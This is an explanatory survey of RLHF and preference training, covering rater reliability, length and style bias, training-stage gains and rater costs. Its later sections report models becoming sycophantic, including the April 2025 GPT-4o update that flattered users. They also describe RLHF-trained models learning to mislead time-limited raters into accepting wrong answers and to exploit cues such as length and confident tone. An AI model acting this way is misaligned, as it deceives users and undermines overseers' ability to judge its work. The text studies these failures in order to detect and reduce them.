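Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on requests from customers whose prompts they had kept out of training. Their best-known result is that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. With both models at 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT won 85% of the time. It still won 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions. (Two of the researchers had spent an hour each looking for the best such prompt.)

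None of these results isolates the effect of comparisons, because InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and comparisons, while GPT-3 was trained on neither. The large InstructGPT's 73% win rate over an SFT model of the same size is more useful. That SFT model was trained on demonstrations by the project's own contractors, which were far better suited to the task than text from a website.

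The team also compared InstructGPT directly with versions of GPT-3 it had trained on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. InstructGPT beat the FLAN version 78% of the time and the T0 version 79%. These results can also be used to check the earlier estimate for Stiennon's models. Against the SFT model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of the time, the T0 version 26.8%, and InstructGPT 73%. From those rates, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN version 87% of the time and the T0 version 88%, about nine points too high. The estimate of 67% for the small summarizer may be too high as well.

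People who had supplied none of InstructGPT's training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did, which suggests that its advantage did not depend on pleasing particular raters. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the raters they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. However, the new raters who compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 came from the same suppliers as the original raters, so their agreement may reflect habits common to that workforce.

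Results on measures other than preference were mixed. On tasks such as summarization, where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%. This comparison is with untuned GPT-3, so it doesn't show whether raters' choices reduced invention further than SFT already had. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

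Plain RLHF lowered scores on public tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced these declines without lowering raters' preference for the model. The resulting model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests. A preference test on customers' requests would not have shown this decline.

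The RLHF model also had more training data, since it used raters' rankings on top of the SFT model's demonstrations. Its training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 4.9 for SFT. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) Both figures are small next to the 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining, but the team didn't test what the same additional effort would have achieved if it had gone into more demonstrations.

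### Adding to demonstrations or replacing them

Stiennon's and Ouyang's policies both began as SFT models. Their results show that comparisons improve a model already trained on demonstrations, but not that a developer can do without demonstrations. To show that comparisons were a better use of money, a study would also have to train the SFT model on more demonstrations.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, came closer to such a test. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 demonstrations and sampled pairs of answers from it for another 10,000 prompts. They paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to choose between the answers, then used several methods to train further models on those choices. They also tested a model that received only supervised fine-tuning, on 52,000 demonstrations. Crowdworkers compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those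 of OpenAI's Davinci003.

| Model | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| LLaMA without fine-tuning | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then more SFT on the preferred answers | 37.9% |
| SFT on 10,000, then the best of 1,024 answers by reward model | 50.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then RLHF | 55.1% |

The first 10,000 demonstrations added 38 percentage points, and RLHF added another 11. The next 42,000 demonstrations added nothing, though the drop from 44.3% to 40.7% could be due to chance. At the book-summary project's pace of 6.5 minutes per demonstration and these crowdworkers' pay of $21 an hour, $3,000 would buy only about 1,300 human-written answers, so the comparisons were the better purchase by this measure.

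However, an earlier Stanford project had generated the demonstrations with Davinci003, the same model that served as the opponent, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would win only half the time. The experiment shows that training on crowdworkers' choices can make a model outperform the one that generated its demonstrations, but training on better demonstrations might have done so too.

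How the team used the raters' choices also mattered. Training a reward model on them worked better than treating each preferred answer as a new demonstration, which didn't improve the model. The SFT model had written those answers itself, so it learned little from imitating them, and this method made no use of the rejected answers.

The test should have corrected for answer length but didn't. Answers averaged 278 characters after SFT and 637 after RLHF. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but the models could write at most 300 tokens, so it must mean characters.) When asked for five common causes of stress, the SFT model named them in one sentence, while the RLHF model explained each one. The crowdworkers generally preferred longer answers. They even rated the RLHF model slightly above ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Without that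 limit, ChatGPT scored 89% on a similar automatic evaluation and the RLHF model scored 44%. Some of the 11-point gain over SFT therefore probably came from length, but we don't know how much.

Raghavendra and colleagues matched budgets more carefully, and their results are the best evidence that part of a larger budget should go to comparisons. They compared human data only with human data and model-written data only with model-written data. However, GPT-4o judged the results for summarization and helpfulness, so those two tests measure a language model's preferences.

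### When a model can skip SFT

Ziegler's summarizer shows that a model can learn from raters' choices without demonstrations. This probably worked because the pretrained model already attempted the task. The researchers ended each post with "TL;DR:", the label that Reddit users put before a summary, and GPT-2 had been trained on enough web text to continue with something like a summary. Raters could then pick the best of four rough attempts.

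Raghavendra and colleagues found that running DPO directly on pretrained models with one billion or three billion parameters produced little or no improvement on any task. At eight billion parameters, DPO improved summaries and instruction following when given enough data, but helped only modestly with school math. The researchers read 50 of the larger model's math answers after DPO on 10,000 pairs and found that it had begun to show some steps but still didn't follow the required format. Loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting model helped only slightly, but using a small share of demonstrations largely fixed the problem.

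Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when every attempt fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, describes a model that was supposed to search for information but wrote malformed queries. Every attempt got the same failing score, so there were no better attempts to reinforce. After SFT on a few hundred correct examples, some attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning could then favor those. Raters would have the same problem if all the answers were equally useless.

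Raghavendra and colleagues note that some recent reasoning models have improved through reinforcement learning without SFT. The models' rewards usually come from a program that checks final answers. These results suggest that demonstrations are sometimes unnecessary, but they don't show that raters' choices can replace them.

### What each stage adds in recent open models

Since 2024, some developers have published enough detail about their training to separate the gains from each stage. *Tülu 3* (2024), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, describes training with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks whether the model's answer is correct or follows an instruction, so this stage needs no raters or learned reward model. The institute's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that RLVR brought notable gains at both model sizes it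 compared.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports scores after each training stage for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table below shows seven of its 17 tests. The last column is for a version trained with about three times as many steps of reinforcement learning.

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | After longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
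| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Chat, adjusted for length (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised the score on 14 of the 17 tests, and the average across all 17 rose by 2.0 points. The largest gain was in chat, where a language model judges which answer is better. The chat score is adjusted for answer length, so this gain is stronger evidence than the unadjusted win rates in *AlpacaFarm*. DPO also improved programming and math scores, so its benefits weren't limited to style. It made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions, such as a required word count.

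RLVR then added 1.7 points on average, and the longer run another 2.9. RLVR helped most on tasks where a program can check the result. The longer run doubled the DPO model's score for following precise instructions but erased the entire gain in chat. This trade-off didn't appear in the seven-billion-parameter version, whose chat score rose from 43.9 to 50.6 with DPO and then to 52.1 with RLVR. A developer who wants good conversation as well as correct answers should test chat again after the final stage.

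These figures measure the value of a preference-tuning stage, not of non-expert raters. *Olmo 3* describes its pairs as "high-contrast", meaning the two answers differ clearly in quality. Such pairs are much easier to label than the close ones that make up much of a rater's work.

Scores from a single sequence can also mislead, because each stage depends on the one before. *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it came directly after SFT, so part of DPO's contribution appears in the scores for the next stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a better design, with five sequences:

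- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then reinforcement learning
- SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning
- SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO

Comparing the last two shows whether order matters, and comparing the third and fourth shows what DPO adds before reinforcement learning. But this design can't show whether a model needs demonstrations, because all five sequences begin with SFT. The models first had to learn to answer with the number of an option.

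Preference tuning could give a model new abilities or make it use existing ones more reliably. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO versions of models that solve formal logic problems, where a program can check the answer. At four billion parameters, both versions solved 7,213 problems at least once, while the DPO version alone solved another 25 and the SFT version alone solved another eight. DPO improved reliability more consistently than it increased the number of problems solved. At 27 billion parameters, it raised the rate of verified correct solutions by 4.6 percentage points, but the DPO version solved only seven additional problems.

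For tasks like these, a developer can often get reliability from the checker. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work and go straight to reinforcement learning on checkable results. But they usually start from an instruct model, which is already fine-tuned to follow instructions, often using comparisons.

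## Where non-expert judgement misleads training

When no program can check an answer, raters must check it themselves, which can take much longer than reading it. They often save time by relying on cues that tend to go with quality, such as length, a confident tone or a neat list. The reward model learns these cues because they help it predict raters' choices, and training then makes them more common in the policy's answers. An early example is Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer, which learned to copy whole sentences.

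### How a slight preference becomes a habit

When the KL penalty is weak, training can make a model use a format almost all the time even if raters only modestly prefer it. Suppose raters choose an answer with a bulleted list over an equally good answer without one 62% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices will score the answer with the list 0.5 points higher. If the starting model uses a list in 20% of its answers, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts that the trained model will use one 29% of the time with β = 1 and 97% of the time with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1.

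Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. If a share p of the starting model's answers has some feature, moving to the best possible policy changes that share by

p × (1 − p) × (m_with − m_without) / m_all

Here m is the average of e^(r/β) over the answers with the feature, the answers without it, or all of them. In the list example with β = 1, the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.65 / 1.13, or about 9 percentage points. A feature that the starting model never produces can't spread, because p is zero. When β is small, a few answers with very high scores dominate the average, so a feature can spread even if answers with it usually score lower.

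### Following length from labels to answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced the effect of length through labels, reward models and trained policies. Of their three datasets, only WebGPT, which contains long answers to general questions, uses human raters' choices. The Stack Exchange labels come from users' upvotes. For RLCD, a set of dialogues, a language model was told to write both the better and the worse answers.

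| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The reward model trained on WebGPT's labels followed length the most closely, even though those labels favored length the least. The researchers attribute this to most of the comparisons being too hard for the reward model to learn from. It predicted only 61.5% of choices in a test, and its scores for the two answers in a pair usually stayed close throughout training. On the few pairs where it became confident, it mostly favored the longer answer, including when that was the wrong choice.

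To calculate the last row, the team grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The 2% for WebGPT is rough because few answers from after training were similar in length to those from before. A run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, gave 15%.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models, which may themselves favor long answers. But picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on length. Training for length under a KL penalty may have taught the policy to give more detail.

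Longer answers often contain more information. Hu et al. (2025) found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length influences AI judges partly through the amount of information in an answer. This helps explain why correcting for length can go too far.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated the cues from the content more directly by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. Three people judged each pair. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36). Reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs.

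Part of the problem is how reward models learn. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, raters preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. They may have chosen it for its content, but a reward model can reduce its loss by scoring lists higher in general.

A developer can spot the problem by plotting the average length of answers during training and checking whether reward still rises among answers of similar length. Several remedies exist, and none requires raters with expertise:

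- *Balancing the data.* Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens and beat those of ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.
- *Adding mismatched answers.* The same team added pairs in which a losing answer to the right question beat a winning answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation between reward and length. The policy's answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230 and won 49% of the time against ordinary RLHF, so they were about as good in the judges' view.
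- *Adding exaggerated answers.* Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward model pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated feature. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and for agreement with the user.

### Confident answers and missed errors

A rater can notice a confident tone at once but may need several minutes to check a fact. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the request had much less effect.

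The researchers next used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously. New crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors when models were told to be cautious than when models had no instruction, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' ratings may also be biased, but this reversal is hard to explain unless tone affected the ratings.

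Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this correlation alone doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the scores. Llama 2, an RLHF model, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar scores. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

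Asking separately about accuracy and style has worked poorly as a remedy with crowdworkers. As an attention check, Hosking's team included some answers to the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither quality depends on the prompt. Their poor opinion of an answer seems to have affected every rating they gave it. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately significantly improved AI judges' evaluations, especially for accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations. Separate questions still help identify which qualities drive an overall preference.

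Checking a sample of facts detects the problem more reliably. If crowdworkers report a 10% error rate and careful checkers find 20%, the crowdworkers are missing about half of the errors. (With 300 answers, the 20% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.) Comparing the two rates separately for confident and cautious answers shows whether tone is responsible. A patient non-expert can check a product description against its specification, but checking a claim about drug interactions takes someone who knows the subject or can judge the medical literature.

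### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by endorsing a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters preferred such answers, using 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features predicted the raters' choices correctly 71.3% of the time.

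Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify a small preference. A 56% chance corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, and with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy would have 11 times the original model's odds of producing that feature.

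The team also tested what happens when the user is wrong. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they paired an answer that persuasively agreed with the user with one that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time.

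This test was deliberately difficult, because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a similar reward model. Some kinds of sycophancy, such as praising a text more when the user said they liked it, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But simply picking the answers that the reward model scored highest reduced other kinds.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They used prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.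 Optimizing against a reward model can therefore make a language model more honest on prompts where the scores favor correction.

#### How much comes from preferences

More recent evidence suggests that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from pretraining through SFT and DPO to release. They separated two behaviors that earlier studies had often combined. One is giving weight to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". All the pretrained models already did this, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong.

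The second behavior is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They gave in more often after SFT, before any training on preferences, so demonstrations can evidently teach this behavior too. In Tülu 3, the SFT model gave in most often and DPO reduced the problem, but in OLMo 2 the problem grew at every stage.

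The effect remained large in the released models. They abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the questions they were least sure about, and from 6% to 52%, depending on the model, on the questions they were surest about. These models had seven or eight billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning, so the rates may not apply to the largest current models.

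In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that research on sycophancy hasn't tested how people perceive the answers. A changed answer may count as sycophantic in a test even if users would see it as reasonable caution.

#### Detecting and reducing it

To detect sycophancy, a developer can ask a model the same factual question with the user's opinion, without it, or with the opposite opinion. The model's answer shouldn't change with the user's opinion. Raters without expertise can see whether an answer agrees with the user, but they may not be able to tell whether the user is wrong.

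Access to sources should help with that. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure this benefit, but they did measure how much a better reward model could achieve. They sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions from a model told to be sycophantic, then used a reward model to pick the best one. With Claude 2's reward model, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. An ideal reward model that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. Putting a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored also helped, though less than the ideal reward model did, and it required no new labels.

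Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. If all agreeing answers scored 0.5 points too high, a penalty of 0.5 would bring agreement back to the starting model's rate. They proved that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The method also needs a program that detects agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

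The bias toward sycophantic answers may be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because a person who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favor an answer that shares it. If so, models trained on ratings from independent raters would be less sycophantic than models trained on ratings from users. Nobody has tested this directly, but companies collect a lot of feedback from users about their own conversations.

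### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

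The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, says OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

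OpenAI's checks before release were extensive, but none of them measured sycophancy. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly in tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. The testers' doubts were better evidence because the testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behavior rather than by whether they enjoyed the conversation.

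OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, let behavior problems block a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing even when the metrics look good. It also planned to run a voluntary early trial and put more emphasis on users' long-term satisfaction. The company announced these changes about a week after the release, too early to measure their effect. Testing for sycophancy requires a clear definition and suitable prompts, but most of the judging doesn't need professional expertise.

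### What public votes reward

Public voting sites provide more evidence about what ordinary users prefer. On LMArena, previously called Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site ranks models by these votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), published by LMSYS, which then ran the site, reported that style strongly affected the rankings, which changed after correcting for length and formatting.

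The site's researchers later added a correction for how positive an answer sounds. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) warn in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that the analysis is observational, so better answers might simply tend to sound more positive. Scale AI's rival site corrects for length, formatting and loading time, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

A developer can also train a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena that differed from the one it released. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that it had been relatively easy to tune a version that ranked near the top (also quoted in Willison, 2025). The released version had no such tuning and ranked lower. This is strong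 evidence that a developer can raise a model's ranking by training for votes, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from style.

Surge AI examined 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells human-labeled data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public votes are unreliable. Even careful raters often disagree on 20–40% of comparisons, so many of the votes Surge AI disagreed with may not be mistakes.

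Voters reward more than style. In a draft paper using LMArena data, the economist Caoui estimates that improvements in models' intelligence account for 61% of the benefit the average user has gained from better models, and 71% for coding. Voters also seem to favor long answers less than some AI judges do. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), correcting AlpacaEval, an AI-judged chat test, for length increased its rank correlation with LMArena from 0.94 to 0.98.

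Anyone using these rankings should compare them with and without style corrections. If a model falls sharply after the correction, someone should check a sample of its winning answers for accuracy. The correction needs no expertise, but it can't identify false answers because it adjusts only for features a program can count.

### When training makes errors harder to notice

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because they don't have time to find the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes this more likely. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. In the other, ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes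 to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

The researchers trained two models for the reading task, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of the same kind of arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

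| | Reading, reward from task judgements | Reading, reward from public votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were wrong before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgements that were wrong after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

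Approval rose in all three experiments, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first experiment, raters' judgements after RLHF were less accurate than a coin toss. The raters hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

The models had only about seven billion parameters, and the programming reward only imitated human judgement. But the reading results come from ordinary reward models, and the increase was about as large with public votes as with task-specific judgements. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

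More time would probably help raters on the reading task. At the book-summary project's pace of 2.5 minutes for 600 tokens, reading the whole passage would take about 21 minutes, seven times the limit. The researchers didn't test longer limits, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Giving more time only to the people who supply the training data may not be enough. The task judgements behind the first reward model came from people with no time limit, and the trained model still misled the timed raters.

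Access to the source wasn't enough either. These raters could search the passage for supporting evidence, but they also needed enough time to read around a quotation and check whether it supported the answer.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models directly for correct answers, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled raters far less often. Most developers can't do this for every prompt, but they can include questions with known answers in their tests. If rater approval rises while accuracy on those questions stays flat, the model is probably becoming more convincing but not more correct.

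The skill needed to prepare such questions depends on the task. For the reading questions, three to five people without a time limit agreed on each correct answer, which took patience more than specialist knowledge. Checking the programs took an average of 34 tests per problem, and writing good tests requires programming skill. The students had that skill, but with only ten minutes and a few tests of their own, they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

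## Choosing between non-experts, experts and AI raters

If raters miss errors, as those programming students did, a developer could hire experienced engineers, give the raters better tools or use a language model as the judge. The prices of these options differ by a factor of tens of thousands, but their reliability differs much less, and the most expensive labels aren't always the most valid.

### What a judgement costs

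Dubois and colleagues offered crowdworkers $0.25 per comparison, or about $15 an hour if each took the expected minute. Raters with more education cost more. Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce training data, advertises $50 to $60 an hour for people with a master's degree or a bachelor's degree and a few years' experience (*Generalist (Must own MacBook)*). For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that judge answers about images, researchers offered experts in mathematics and 30 academic subjects $250 an hour. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

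Advertised rates vary widely even within a field. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed pay from $24 to $300 an hour across platforms for work in law, medicine and finance. These rates exclude the platforms' own fees.

The table shows what $10,000 would buy. The times for generalists and specialists are assumptions, since published studies rarely report them. The AI price is what Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o comparisons of math answers.

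| Rater | Hourly pay | Minutes per comparison | Cost per comparison | Comparisons for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | $15 | 1 | $0.25 | 40,000 |
| Educated generalist | $55 | 4 | $3.67 | about 2,700 |
| Specialist | $250 | 10 | $41.67 | 240 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | $0.0011 | about 9 million |

AI raters are also much faster. In *Whose Gold?*, models running on a single workstation made 5,000 judgements in 49 to 122 minutes, depending on the model. A crowdworker making one comparison a minute would need 83 hours.

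At these prices, an expert has to be much better than a non-expert to be worth hiring. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and each non-expert 75%, and that their errors are independent. The majority choice of five non-experts is also right about 90% of the time and costs $1.25. But if a persuasive mistake fools the non-experts so often that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, so adding raters makes the labels worse.

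### Where experts and the crowd disagree

MultiPref is useful for comparing non-experts with experts because two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of answers. All 189 raters came from Prolific, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the dataset's creators classed raters as experts based on their education, such as a bachelor's or graduate degree. A historian with a doctorate could therefore count as an expert on a chemistry question.

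*Whose Gold?* compares crowdworkers with experts on the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts did too. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, mostly because one group called a tie. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%. These pairs are probably easier than the rest, but including the rest makes the result depend on how the analyst settles a split between two raters in the same group. Depending on the rule, the share of opposite winners in the full dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%.

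These figures show that the choice of raters affects the labels, but not which group was right, because there is no answer key. Two knowledgeable groups can disagree almost as much. On 246 similarly clear comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

The two groups still ranked the six models in each dataset in the same order, partly because the models' win rates were far enough apart. *Whose Gold?* estimates that, with win rates spread over the same range, changing the group of raters would alter the order in 28% of cases with six models, 86% with ten and nearly all with twenty.

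#### When GPT-4 seemed to agree with the experts

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared highly educated in-house raters, trained over several rounds, with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and math. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%, or about nine pairs, so in most of their disagreements one group picked a winner and the other did not.

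The researchers then used GPT-4 to judge 85 examples, which staff had picked mainly because the human groups disagreed about them. GPT-4 matched the trained raters on 64% of these and the public on 44%. The 64% isn't directly comparable to the earlier 70% agreement between the public and trained raters, because the 70% comes from a broad set of examples. The paper nevertheless presents the two figures side by side, which suggests that GPT-4 agreed with trained raters less often than the public did.

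Suppose GPT-4 matches the trained raters on 90% of the examples where they agree with the public and 50% of those where they don't. On the original examples, where the two groups agree 70% of the time, GPT-4 would match the trained raters 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the public. On a sample of only disagreements, it would match them 50% of the time. Selecting only disagreements also lowers GPT-4's agreement with the public, because GPT-4 can't match both groups when they differ.

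The 85 examples can't all have been disagreements, since 64% and 44% add up to more than 100%. The paper also reports that the trained raters differed from both the public and GPT-4 in 9% of cases. Taken literally, the three figures imply that the human groups agreed on at least 60% of a sample chosen for disagreement. The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 judges like a trained rater, and it doesn't reliably show how often GPT-4 would do so on ordinary prompts.

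### Experts disagree with one another

The two experts who judged each MultiPref pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. Collecting only one expert verdict per pair and treating it as correct would hide this disagreement.

Physicians also disagree, even though expertise clearly matters in medicine. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests medical answers against criteria written by physicians, and physicians also judged whether answers met some of those criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looks for the sources of their disagreements. Even after allowing for how particular physicians treated particular criteria, 81.8% of the variation remained unexplained. In 94.1% of cases, only two physicians gave a judgement, so most disagreements were one against one. No physician judged the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate lasting differences in medical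 opinion from inconsistency by individual physicians.

Clear instructions help experts as well as non-experts. *Multimodal RewardBench* reports difficulty getting its highly paid experts to agree. They agreed more when asked to focus on major errors and omissions, which left less room for differences of taste.

### What specialists contributed to a large dataset

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used general raters for ordinary prompts, but required a relevant degree to rate science and math answers and experience as a software engineer to rate code. More than 6,400 people took part, including fluent speakers of 13 languages. They could search the internet but weren't allowed to use language models.

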